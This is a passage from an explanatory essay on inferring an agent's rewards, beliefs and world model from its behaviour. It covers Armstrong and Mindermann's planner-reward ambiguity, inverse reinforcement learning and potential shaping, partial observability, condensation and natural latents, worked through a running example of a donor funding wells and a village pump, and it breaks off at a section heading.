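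Real agents also do better at some goals than at others. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the same problem by testing each transition separately, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition.

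Both theorems recover the true probabilities, because an agent that performs this well can't be badly wrong about them. But to understand the donor, the analyst needs her beliefs, whether or not they are true. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover an agent's beliefs if the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own world model. It would recover the faulty map of Levine's pizza drone, for example. The recovered model may be false, as may the causal models that an analyst can derive from a ranking of interventions.

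This variant assumes less than Savage's theorem, since the agent only has to be roughly consistent with its beliefs and never has to rank the options it rejects. But the analyst must be able to set the agent's goals, which is easier with a robot than with a donor. The variant also requires an agent that observes the whole state of its environment. Richens and colleagues don't establish what an agent would have to learn about the parts of the state it can't see, so their result doesn't cover wells that nobody inspects.

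### When planning may be faulty

These methods all assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. The analyst knows her environment and her whole policy, and tries to work out the planner and the reward function.

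Many pairs fit. For a donor who gives to A, they include these three:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the programme with the highest expected reward | 1 for a working well, 0 for a failed one |
| Chooses the programme with the lowest expected reward | −1 for a working well, 0 for a failed one |
| Gives to A, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The second donor hates working wells but plans perversely, so she always chooses the programme with the lowest expected value of her own reward function, −R. That programme has the highest expected value of R, so her choices match the first donor's in every environment, and observing her in new situations would not help tell the two apart. The third planner can also match any record of choices, because we can define it to do whatever the observed donor does in each situation, regardless of the reward function. Her policy alone therefore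 can't rule out any reward function.

This matters to any trustee who wants to act on her behalf. If any reward function might be hers, then whatever he does, his regret under at least one of them will be half the maximum possible or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

It is tempting to reply that the perverse planner and the indifferent one are far-fetched, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument that this doesn't help has three steps:

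1. Given any planner and reward that fit, a short extra program applies one to the other and produces the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a short extra program produces a degenerate pair, such as the planner that ignores rewards combined with a reward of zero. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Given the intended pair, a program needs only two minus signs to produce the perverse planner with the opposite reward. These two pairs are therefore about equally simple.

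The argument still works if the shortest description of the donor's policy is "she wants working wells and sometimes misjudges the odds". A program can calculate the policy from this description, discard the description, and attach the planner that ignores rewards, which adds little to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes, and this information isn't in her policy.

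These results are partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair takes a single symbol, but only if they already knew which pair was intended. The argument against a general preference for simplicity seems convincing, but it doesn't rule out specific assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and think the analyst needs them.

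One common assumption is that people mostly choose well and that their mistakes are random. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that economists and computer scientists separately arrived at nearly the same formula, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. But the economists assume that people choose optimally, and that their choices look random because the analyst can see only some of their reasons.

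Both versions exclude the perverse planner, since better actions must be more likely. They also exclude a planner that ignores rewards, unless the person chooses completely at random. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used this approach to estimate drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But drivers usually know the roads and soon find out if they chose badly, so their mistakes are probably small. A donor who never hears whether her wells work can't learn from her mistakes in this way.

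The assumption also fails when mistakes are systematic. Take the donor who cares about wells but gives to C every year because she confuses the chance of a good report with the chance of a working well. An analyst who expects random mistakes will become more and more confident that she likes good reports for their own sake.

A better model would include the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give disproportionate weight to the immediate future. This method can correct only for biases the analyst has thought of. Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited mental resources. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people's goals are roughly those of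 evolution.

The analyst could also study her planning in a task where the reward is known. Suppose the donor plays a game for money with three boxes, one each for A, B and C. Each box is as likely to contain a prize as its counterpart is to provide a working well, and as likely to show a green light as its counterpart is to send a good report. If she keeps choosing the box that always shows a green light, although it contains a prize only 30% of the time, she probably makes the same mistake with wells. The analyst can then correct for the mistake and conclude that her gifts to C are compatible with wanting working wells. This assumes that she wants the money and plans the same way for wells as for prizes.

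Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests they already share assumptions of this kind. If the donor cried on hearing that a well had failed, most people would conclude she had wanted it to work, even if she had given to C. They would rely on what they know about people, since a perverse planner who hated wells could have made the same gift and cried at the same news.

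## Recovering rewards from sequences of actions

Repeated choices add a further difficulty, even if the analyst knows what the donor believes and how well she plans. An action can appeal to her for its own sake or for the situation it leads to, and her behaviour shows only how the combined appeal compares with that of her other options.

The usual model for such agents is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. A *reward function* r(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps from now count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards.

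*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's reward function from its policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000, because engineers often don't know which reward to give a machine and hope to infer one from human demonstrations. Economists already had a very similar method, which John Rust used in 1987 to study when to replace bus engines. They mainly use it to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a Danish study that inferred car buyers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars and used them to predict what would happen under much lower taxes.

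### Potential shaping

Suppose the donor now looks after a single village pump. Each year she sees whether it works, then pays a mechanic or waits. The pump will work next year if she pays, but if she waits, its seals will wear out and it will be broken. A year with a working pump is worth 1 to her, paying costs her 0.5, and γ is 0.9. Paying therefore gains her 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, whether or not the pump works now.

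The analyst can change these rewards a great deal without changing what she does. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*. Add the discounted potential of the next state to each reward and subtract the potential of the present state:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where E[Φ(s′)] is the expected potential of the next state. Along any sequence of states, the potential added at one step cancels the potential subtracted at the next. If the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The total for every policy therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues described this *potential shaping* in 1999.

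Here is the result if a broken pump has potential 0 and a working one has potential 10:

| State and action | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, pays | 0.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −0.5 |
| Working, waits | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| Broken, pays | −0.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 8.5 |
| Broken, waits | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Suppose the pump works now. Under the original rewards, paying every year is worth 5 in total, and waiting a year and then paying every year is worth 4.6. Under the new rewards, the totals are −5 and −5.4. Both have dropped by 10, so paying from the start is still better by 0.4. But read literally, the new rewards describe someone who dislikes working pumps and loves having broken ones repaired.

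### When shaping is the only ambiguity

So far, the donor has always chosen the best action. The standard formula for noisy choice instead makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. Economists derive this formula by assuming that the agent has reasons we don't see, but computer scientists can also derive it by giving the agent a bonus for the randomness, or *entropy*, of its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two derivations predict exactly the same behaviour, so we can't tell from any record of choices which one applies.

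If we fix the precision of the donor's choices at 1, an advantage of 0.4 gives odds of e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1, so she now pays in 60% of years in both states.

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that potential shaping is the only ambiguity in recovering rewards in the economists' model. Haoyang Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for entropy-regularised agents in 2021. As Kang states it, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping, provided that the transition probabilities and discount factor are known and fixed.

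The proof that nothing else is hidden takes only a few lines. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, including any entropy bonus, and let π(a | s) be the probability of action a. The choice rule implies that

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

Suppose two reward functions produce the same policy. If we subtract one reward's version of this equation from the other's, the left-hand sides cancel, so the rewards must differ by a shaping term whose potential is the difference between the two value functions.

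The equation also yields a reward function that requires no knowledge of the pump. If we set V to zero everywhere, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, about −0.51 for paying and −0.91 for waiting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that such a reward fits any policy that gives every action some chance. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the donor is pursuing anything beyond her habits.

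Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the theorem also holds with infinitely many states and actions, for processes that end after a fixed number of steps. The potentials can then differ from step to step, and the rewards for situations the agent never reaches are also unknown. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they show that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded sequences. But their measure of error excludes differences in reward that never affect behaviour, so the ambiguity remains.

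An agent that always takes the best action reveals much less than a random chooser. Suppose a working year is worth v to the donor and paying costs her c. If she always takes the best action and pays every year, we learn only that c is at most 0.9v. If she is a random chooser who pays 60% of the time, we learn that 0.9v − c = 0.4. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives the linear inequalities that costs must satisfy when agents never err and their costs depend only on the state. In the pump example, these inequalities reduce to the condition that a broken year costs at least as much as a working one. Equal costs also satisfy this condition, because an indifferent donor might pay every year.

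### Fixing the potential by convention

The economists' usual remedy is to choose one action in each state, the *anchor*, and assume its reward is known. In the bus-engine study the anchor was replacing the engine. If the anchor's reward is zero, the equation for log π becomes

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s),

where the next state is the one that follows the anchor action. This has exactly one bounded solution, and once we know V, the same equation for log π gives all the other rewards.

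Waiting while the pump works is worth 1 to the donor, because the village has water that year. Assuming that waiting is worth nothing seems a natural anchor, but it gives V = 9.13 in both states and a reward of 0.4 for paying, whether the pump works or not. The analyst would wrongly conclude that she simply likes to pay mechanics.

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit the policies the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Each is right about a different use of the estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that any reward function that fits the policy gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. For example, if the pump works now, always paying is worth 4 more than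 never paying under both the donor's true rewards (5 against 1) and the anchored ones (4 against 0). The anchor matters when the analyst interprets individual rewards or predicts what the donor would do in a different environment.

Sometimes the anchor is well justified. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments and have to pay for some of them. A reader who gives up gets nothing from the story, then or later, so setting the reward for quitting to zero is plausible. The researchers could then separate how much readers enjoy an instalment from how much they look forward to the next one. They used the result to predict the effects of making different instalments free.

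Other conventions fix an average instead of a single reward. The analyst might set the average reward across all actions to zero in every state, or estimate it from separate data. In medicine, the analyst could estimate the average reward of standard care from records of how patients fared under it. This replaces a guess with a measurement only if the recorded outcomes measure what the decision-maker values.

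Another remedy is to require that rewards depend only on the state. According to Kang, this identifies the reward up to an added constant exactly when only constant potentials give a shaping term that is the same for every action. The old pump meets this condition. Paying leads to a working pump and waiting to a broken one, so the shaping terms can match only if the two states' potentials are equal. An analyst who assumed that rewards depend only on the state would find that a working year is worth 0.44 more than a broken one, since 0.9 × 0.44 is about 0.4. The true difference is 1, and the estimate is too low because it ignores how much she minds paying.

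Justin Fu and colleagues built the same restriction into a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. In one test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot failed completely when trained with an earlier method that doesn't separate the reward from the potential, but learned to crawl using the separated reward. Kang shows that the guarantee behind the method requires rewards that depend only on the state, deterministic transitions, sufficiently connected states, and training that reaches its exact optimum, and the ambiguity can return if any of these conditions fails.

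### What changes with the pump

Suppose the charity installs a more durable pump. If the donor waits, the new pump stays as it is, working or broken. If she pays, it works next year, as the old one did. Her rewards haven't changed, and we can calculate how often she would pay under each reward function that fits her earlier behaviour.

| Reward function | Old pump, either state | Durable pump, working | Durable pump, broken |
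|---|---|---|---|
| Her true rewards | 60% | 38% | 73% |
| Shaped with potentials 0 and 10 | 60% | over 99% | 39% |
| Waiting set to zero | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Depends only on the state | 60% | 50% | 66% |

All four fit the old data perfectly, but only the first predicts the new behaviour. The others fail because a shaping term depends on the transition probabilities. With the old pump, waiting while it worked led to a broken pump, so potentials of 0 and 10 changed the reward for waiting by −10. With the durable pump, waiting leads to a working pump, so the potentials cancel only if the change is −1. Reusing the old rewards therefore leaves an unwarranted penalty of 9 on waiting.

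Some predictions are the same under all of these reward functions. Suppose the mechanic raised his fee for the old pump, which lowered the donor's reward for paying by 0.2 in all four cases. Each would then predict that she pays 55% of the time, because the transitions haven't changed and the potentials still cancel. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues that identifies broader classes of predictions with this property.

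If the analyst can observe the donor with both pumps, her choices with the durable one can settle the question. The analyst has to assume that she understands how the durable pump works, that her choices are as precise as before, and that she doesn't care which pump she has. When the durable pump is working, both actions leave it working, so her odds of paying depend only on the immediate rewards. If a working pump has potential k and a broken one has potential 0, the reward for paying minus the reward for waiting is −0.5 + 0.9k. If she pays 38% of the time, this difference is −0.5, so k = 0, and only her true rewards are left, apart from an arbitrary constant.

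Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for two environments with sufficiently different transitions. We can find the exact condition by applying the shaping theorem to each environment. Suppose a change d(s, a) in the rewards leaves behaviour the same in both. Then there must be potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ such that, for every state and action,

γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = d(s, a) = γ₂E₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s).

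With n states, setting the two outer expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, with 2n unknown potentials. Constant potentials always solve these equations, but they only add the same number to every reward. The reward is therefore identified up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1, because the equations then have no other solutions.

The two pumps give four equations in four unknowns, so the rank has to be three. It is three because d must be the same for paying and waiting when the durable pump is working. With the old pump, these two changes are 0.9Φ₁(working) − Φ₁(working) and 0.9Φ₁(broken) − Φ₁(working), which are equal only if Φ₁(working) = Φ₁(broken).

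A different discount factor can also help reveal which reward the donor has. Suppose she keeps the old pump but expects the charity to close soon, so γ falls to 0.5. Next year's water is now worth 0.5 to her today, which equals the cost of paying, so she pays half the time. A donor who merely liked paying would still pay 60% of the time. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors.

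Adding new pumps won't show whether the donor is glad when it rains, because she still can't affect the rain. If the state included the rain (good or failed) as well as the pump's condition, there would be four states. The rank condition would then require a rank of seven, but the rank could never be more than six.

If the donor always chose optimally, her choices would still give only inequalities. With the durable pump, she would stop paying once it worked, which shows that paying costs her something. To measure that cost, the analyst could vary the success rate of the mechanic who services the old pump. She should pay only if 0.9 times his success rate exceeds 0.5, so she would start paying once his rate passed about 56%. From that threshold, the analyst could infer that paying costs her half as much as a working year is worth.

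Often the analyst has neither a second environment nor a convincing anchor, but must still decide what to do in a new situation. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare picking any reward function that fits the data, guarding against the worst one, and averaging over them. They favour averaging, but show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more probable than others before the analyst has seen any data. They correct this bias and derive a formula for the average reward. This average is a reasonable compromise when the analyst has to act, but it is not evidence that the donor's own rewards are close to it.

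### Rewards for states the agent can't see

In a *partially observed* Markov decision process, the agent sees observations that depend on the state, but not the state itself. Suppose the donor has the old pump again but can't see it. The mechanic succeeds 80% of the time, and the donor receives reports as reliable as programme A's. After she pays, the chance that the pump works is therefore the same as for A's well, 92.3% with a good report and 36.4% with a bad one. If she waits, she knows the pump is broken, whatever the report says.

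Her *belief*, meaning her probabilities for the hidden states, now serves as the state. Her next belief depends only on her current belief, her action and the next report. Her expected reward is the average of the rewards for the hidden states, weighted by her belief.

To reconstruct these beliefs, the analyst must know what she believed at the start, how she thinks her actions affect the pump, and how she thinks the reports depend on it. With a mechanic who succeeds 80% of the time, the advantage of paying is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so she pays 55% of the time. If the analyst knew that paying costs her 0.5, but thought that she trusted the mechanic completely, the analyst would solve 0.9v − 0.5 = 0.22 and conclude that v, the value of a working year to her, is only 0.8.

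Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's probabilities are the true ones, so the analyst can estimate them from records. If the reward is known instead, behaviour can reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. Researchers used the players' choices of where to serve, along with some assumptions about the form of their beliefs, to estimate how the players thought each serve affected their chances. An analyst who knows neither the rewards nor the beliefs again faces the ambiguity between utility and probability, this time at every step.

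If the beliefs are known, we can apply the shaping theorem to them. This alone makes the rewards harder to recover, because each possible belief has its own potential. But if rewards attach to the hidden states, expected reward must be a weighted sum of the agent's probabilities for those states, and any change the analyst makes to it must have the same form. This limits the potentials too. The potential of a belief is minus the expected discounted total of these changes if she repeats one action forever. Her future beliefs, averaged over the reports she might get, equal the probabilities she would predict now without any reports, so the potential is also a weighted sum of her present probabilities.

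There is therefore one unknown potential for each hidden state, just as there would be if she could see the pump. This holds if the analyst observes her choices at enough different beliefs that the table of those beliefs, like the posterior matrix, has rank equal to the number of hidden states. The pump has only two states, so two different beliefs are enough. A second environment can then remove the remaining ambiguity, as before. The argument still assumes that her rewards depend on the pump, not on her own beliefs or history.

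Krishnamurthy considers a narrower class of problems, in which an agent gathers evidence until it decides to stop. For example, a sensor has to decide when it has seen enough to report a change. The analyst tries to reconstruct the costs of continuing and stopping from the agent's decisions, and to test whether the agent acts as an ideal Bayesian detector would.

Even with rational expectations, the analyst may not be able to work out the hidden process from records. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson et al., 2026) studies a robot that tries random actions on a system it can't see inside, such as a lock. The method groups together hidden states that look alike to the robot. Under certain conditions, it recovers how the system moves between groups, but not how it moves between states within a group. The paper also constructs two systems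 whose hidden states change in different ways, but which give every sequence of observations the same probability whatever the robot does. If the donor's pump were like this, the analyst could not tell, even from a complete record of payments and reports, which of the two processes the donor was trying to influence. The analyst would have to ask the donor, or assume that hidden states that look alike are worth the same to her.

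## Why a shared world model costs less than a list of valued observations

An analyst who can't tell which hidden process the donor wants to influence could describe her preferences only in terms of what she observes. But that description can become enormous once she makes more than a few observations. A description that mentions the well stays short, though its simplicity alone doesn't prove that she cares about the well.

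### Counting the numbers

Suppose the charity puts ten sensors in the village, and each sends the donor one yes-or-no reading. One detects water in the pipe, another movement of the pump handle, a third damp ground under the tap, and so on. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of readings. To allow for every way the sensors might be related, she needs a probability for each set. The probabilities sum to one, so she can work out the last from the other 1,023.

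The readings are related mainly because they all depend on whether the well works. Suppose they are independent of one another once we know whether it works. She then needs 21 numbers: one for the probability that the well works, and two for each of the ten sensors, giving the probability of a "yes" if the well works and if it doesn't. An eleventh sensor would add two numbers to this model and 1,024 to the unrestricted one.

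The model with 21 numbers assumes that the sensors fail independently, which could be false. If two sensors run off the same battery, they will sometimes fail together, and the model will underestimate how often. She could add a variable for the battery and still need far fewer than 1,023 numbers. But if every sensor affected every other in a different way, no small model would be accurate.

Listing her preferences takes even more numbers. Twenty sensors can produce 1,048,576 histories for each programme she might fund, so valuing every history separately for A, B and C takes over three million numbers. Suppose instead that she values a working well at 1 and a failed one at 0. If the sensors work the same way in all three programmes, her world model needs 40 numbers for the sensors and three for the chances that the wells work. Her utility adds two more, but these only set the zero and the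 unit, so the only information it adds is which outcome she prefers.

This comparison overstates the world model's advantage, because a utility over histories doesn't have to be a table. Suppose a donor values each history at the chance that the well works. The odds of a working well are the chance that it works divided by the chance that it doesn't, and each reading multiplies these odds by a fixed factor, whatever the other sensors show. If the sensors are as reliable as A's reports, a "yes" triples the odds and a "no" divides them by seven. So for any one programme, she can calculate the value of all million histories from 21 numbers: the odds when every sensor reads "no", and, for each sensor, the factor by which the odds rise when its reading changes to "yes".

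These 21 numbers are fewer than the 41 in a world model for one programme. But to choose between programmes, she also needs to know how likely each history is, and the 21 numbers don't include those probabilities. She still has to predict twenty related readings, which takes the fewest numbers if she predicts them from the state of the well.

### What the model is shared between

People who call a world model "shared" may have any of these savings in mind:

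- Several sensors depend on one latent variable, so she needs fewer numbers to predict them.
- Prediction and evaluation use the same model.
- Several goals, or several hypotheses about how the world works, use the same variables.
- Several agents have matching concepts, so one can express another's goals in its own terms.

The count of 21 against 1,023 concerns only the sensors. Using one model for both prediction and evaluation also helps the donor value new kinds of observation. Suppose the charity adds a camera. By comparing its pictures with the other readings, she learns that it shows water 95% of the time if the well works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If she previously gave the well a 0.6 chance of working, a picture of water raises this to 0.57/0.59, or about 0.97. She now knows how much the picture is worth to her without having to decide separately how much she values pictures.

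A shared world model also makes it easy to change the goal. A hydrologist who wanted wells to fail so that he could study them could use the donor's entire model and just swap the 1 and the 0. If they each kept a table of valued histories instead, almost every entry would differ between the two tables.

None of this guarantees that two agents have matching concepts. The donor and her trustee could predict every sensor equally well using different small sets of variables.

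### Models that fit inside the agent

An agent is part of the world it models, so it has to store its model in a small part of that world. In his review of *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth compares the solution to *lazy evaluation*, a standard programming technique. A program can define an infinite list by a rule, then compute only the members that a later step requires. Similarly, the donor may know that villages contain households, households contain people, and people need a certain amount of water each day, without having thought about any particular household. If she wonders how many people a well would serve, she works out only that part of the model. Wentworth thinks human reasoning clearly works something like this, since nobody estimates the state of the whole world to answer a question.

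This explains how someone can have a utility over worlds even though she could never take in a whole world. Her utility can be a short rule about things her model could generate, such as "add up the water that each villager gets". To choose between two programmes, she needs to generate only the parts of the world that would differ between them.

But she could value histories the same way, by storing a rule that gives the value of any history and applying it only to the few she needs to consider. If she can use lazy evaluation, limited memory is no reason to prefer one kind of utility to the other.

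Lazy evaluation also doesn't always save time. Updating the odds after twenty readings is easy, but if a model has many latent variables that affect one another, working out what the readings imply can take impractically long. Looking up a number in a table is quick, however the number was calculated. An agent with plenty of memory and little time might therefore do better to store part of the table.

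### One basic model for many hypotheses

If the donor is unsure which model is right, it is unclear what her utility should be a function of. Kosoy, a reviewer, suggested attaching utility to a fixed, coarse "basic model" and mapping every detailed hypothesis to it. In the formal version, the basic model must allow whatever a hypothesis predicts, after mapping. Its rules for how states change are therefore deliberately loose, and allow a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the basic model put the chance that a working well fails within a year at exactly 10%, it would contradict every hypothesis with a different failure rate.

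Suppose the donor considers 1,000 hypotheses about pumps and groundwater, each with 500 states. Assigning a reward to each state of each hypothesis would take 500,000 numbers, whereas the basic model needs two, one for working wells and one for failed wells. But if the maps to the basic model listed every state, they would have 500,000 entries in total. The proposal substantially reduces how much she has to specify only if the maps are short rules, such as "the well works if the tap gives at least ten litres a minute".

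A stronger reason to adopt a shared basic model is that her goal stays the same when her beliefs change. A working well has the same utility for her whichever theory of groundwater the evidence leads her to believe. If her rewards were tied to separate hypotheses, an analyst who had observed her only while she believed one theory could not tell what she would want under the next. The drawback is that the basic model never changes. Someone whose basic model contained ghosts would have to fit every later discovery into a world with ghosts.

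### Condensation

Kosoy's proposal doesn't explain why an agent would have one set of basic variables rather than another. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is meant to identify which variables are worth having. Demski (2025) introduces it in *Condensation* by contrasting it with compression. A compressed file is as short as possible, but we usually have to unpack all of it to answer any question about its contents. Condensation instead organises information so that we can answer each question by reading as little as possible.

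Demski illustrates the theory with an information desk, where clerks answer visitors' questions by consulting notebooks. It has five parts:

1. The *given variables* are the answers to the questions that visitors might ask.
2. The *latent variables* are the contents of the notebooks.
3. Each notebook has tags for the questions to which it contributes. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The notebooks tagged with a question must together be enough to answer it.
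4. The *simple score* for a set of questions is the total entropy of the notebooks fetched. Entropy measures how much information it takes, on average, to record something, and the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.
5. The *conditioned score* takes into account that a notebook can build on more general ones. If the clerk always has the notebook on differential equations to hand when opening the one on fluid mechanics, the second needn't repeat the first. So the conditioned score counts only what each notebook adds to the more general ones.

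Neither score can be lower than the entropy of the answers. If the conditioned score equals that entropy for every set of questions, the notebooks are a *perfect condensation*.

For a small example, toss a gold, a silver and a copper coin, all fair. Ana records the gold and silver results, and Ben records the gold and copper ones. Visitors may ask for Ana's record, Ben's record or both. Here are the simple scores, in bits, for three ways of organising the notebooks:

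| Notebooks | Ana's record | Ben's record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, tagged with both questions; silver for Ana; copper for Ben | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ana's whole record; Ben's whole record | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All three results in one notebook | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With separate records, the clerk has to read the gold result twice when a visitor asks for both records. With a single notebook, the clerk has to read the copper result even if the visitor wants only Ana's record. Giving the gold coin its own notebook avoids both unnecessary readings.

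We can also keep the gold notebook and put Ana's and Ben's whole records in the other two. The simple scores are then 3, 3 and 5. But a clerk who has read the gold notebook learns only one new bit from each record, so the conditioned scores are 2, 2 and 3, and this condensation is perfect too.

Eisenstat proves that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same given variables roughly correspond. When both are perfect, each latent variable, taken together with the more general ones above it, contains the same information as its counterpart. In the two perfect arrangements above, Ana's own notebook contains only the silver result in one and both the silver and gold results in the other. But when the clerk reads it together with the gold notebook, the clerk gets the same information in both arrangements.

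The theory works less well when no single answer reveals the latent variable. Demski gives the example of repeated tosses of a biased coin, where the natural latent variable is the bias. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, and the questions are about two individual tosses. Recording the bias takes one bit, and each toss takes another 0.47 bits. Recording the bias and one toss takes 1.47 bits, when the minimum for the toss alone is 1. Recording the bias and both tosses takes 1.94 bits, when the minimum for the two tosses is 1.68. If each question is instead about a separate batch of ten tosses, either batch will almost certainly reveal the bias, and recording the bias along with one batch takes only about 0.003 bits more than the minimum for that batch.

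Sometimes no arrangement is perfect. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the three questions are how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of the answers are unrelated, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. Three separate notebooks hold three bits, but the three answers together contain only two, because any two determine the third.

Demski also points out that the theory counts only what the clerks fetch, not how much the desk has to store or how hard the clerks have to think. If storage didn't matter and the clerks could fetch just what they needed, the best library would contain a separate compressed answer to every possible question, which corresponds to valuing each history one by one. If only storage mattered, everything would go into one dense block. Separate, reusable concepts are most useful when storage and fetching both matter. Eisenstat's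 theory favours them partly because it requires clerks to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, a rule Demski finds hard to justify except by its results.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach the same question through translation. They note that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have mostly identified the possible meanings before hearing it. But two models can make identical predictions with entirely different latent variables, so Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that her concepts are definable in terms of another's.

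Suppose Alice and Bob each model two observable things, X₁ and X₂. They agree on how to divide what they observe into these two parts, and on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂. Each model also has a latent variable that satisfies *mediation*, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, exactly when hers also satisfies *redundancy*. Redundancy means that we could work out the variable's value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. They call a variable with both properties a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is at least approximately a natural latent, because we can measure it in any small region, and the details of well-separated regions are unrelated once we know it.

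If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, then it is information they have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine Alice's as well. Conversely, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. So if Alice's variable is a function of any variable Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone.

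The theorem still works if its conditions hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the majority side, heads or tails, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. Since the bias satisfies mediation exactly, knowing it can leave at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

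We can apply the same test to the well. Before any report, the donor's uncertainty about whether A's well works is 0.72 bits. One report of A's usual reliability leaves 0.51 bits, so it is far from determining whether the well works. Ten independent sensors of the same reliability leave about 0.04 bits. With twenty sensors in two groups of ten, whether the well works is therefore close to a natural latent. If the trustee gives the readings the same probabilities as the donor does, and his latent variable explains how the two groups are related, that variable must determine whether the well works, with at most about 0.08 bits of uncertainty left.

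Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents requires the agents to make identical predictions about two sets of observations, but lets them disagree about everything else. Eisenstat's theory, condensation, requires them to start from the same given variables, with the same probabilities. Demski suggests reading the given variables as questions the agents want to answer, which may be about things nobody observes. That makes condensation more widely applicable, but if the analyst includes "does the well work?" among the variables, both agents have the concept from the start and the theorem doesn't explain how they got it. Condensation also covers details that matter to only one question, such as the silver coin, which natural latents leave out.

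According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and would rather explain what agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski replies that Eisenstat's own mathematics gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables.

Both results are most useful for analyzing preferences when observations nearly determine the hidden facts. If twenty sensors all but settle whether the well works, another agent's model will contain something that matches that fact. But if the donor gets only one unreliable report, the trustee could predict it without having any concept of a working well. Even a perfect translation would only help the trustee find the donor's variable in his own model, not determine whether she values it.

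### Whether economy identifies what she values

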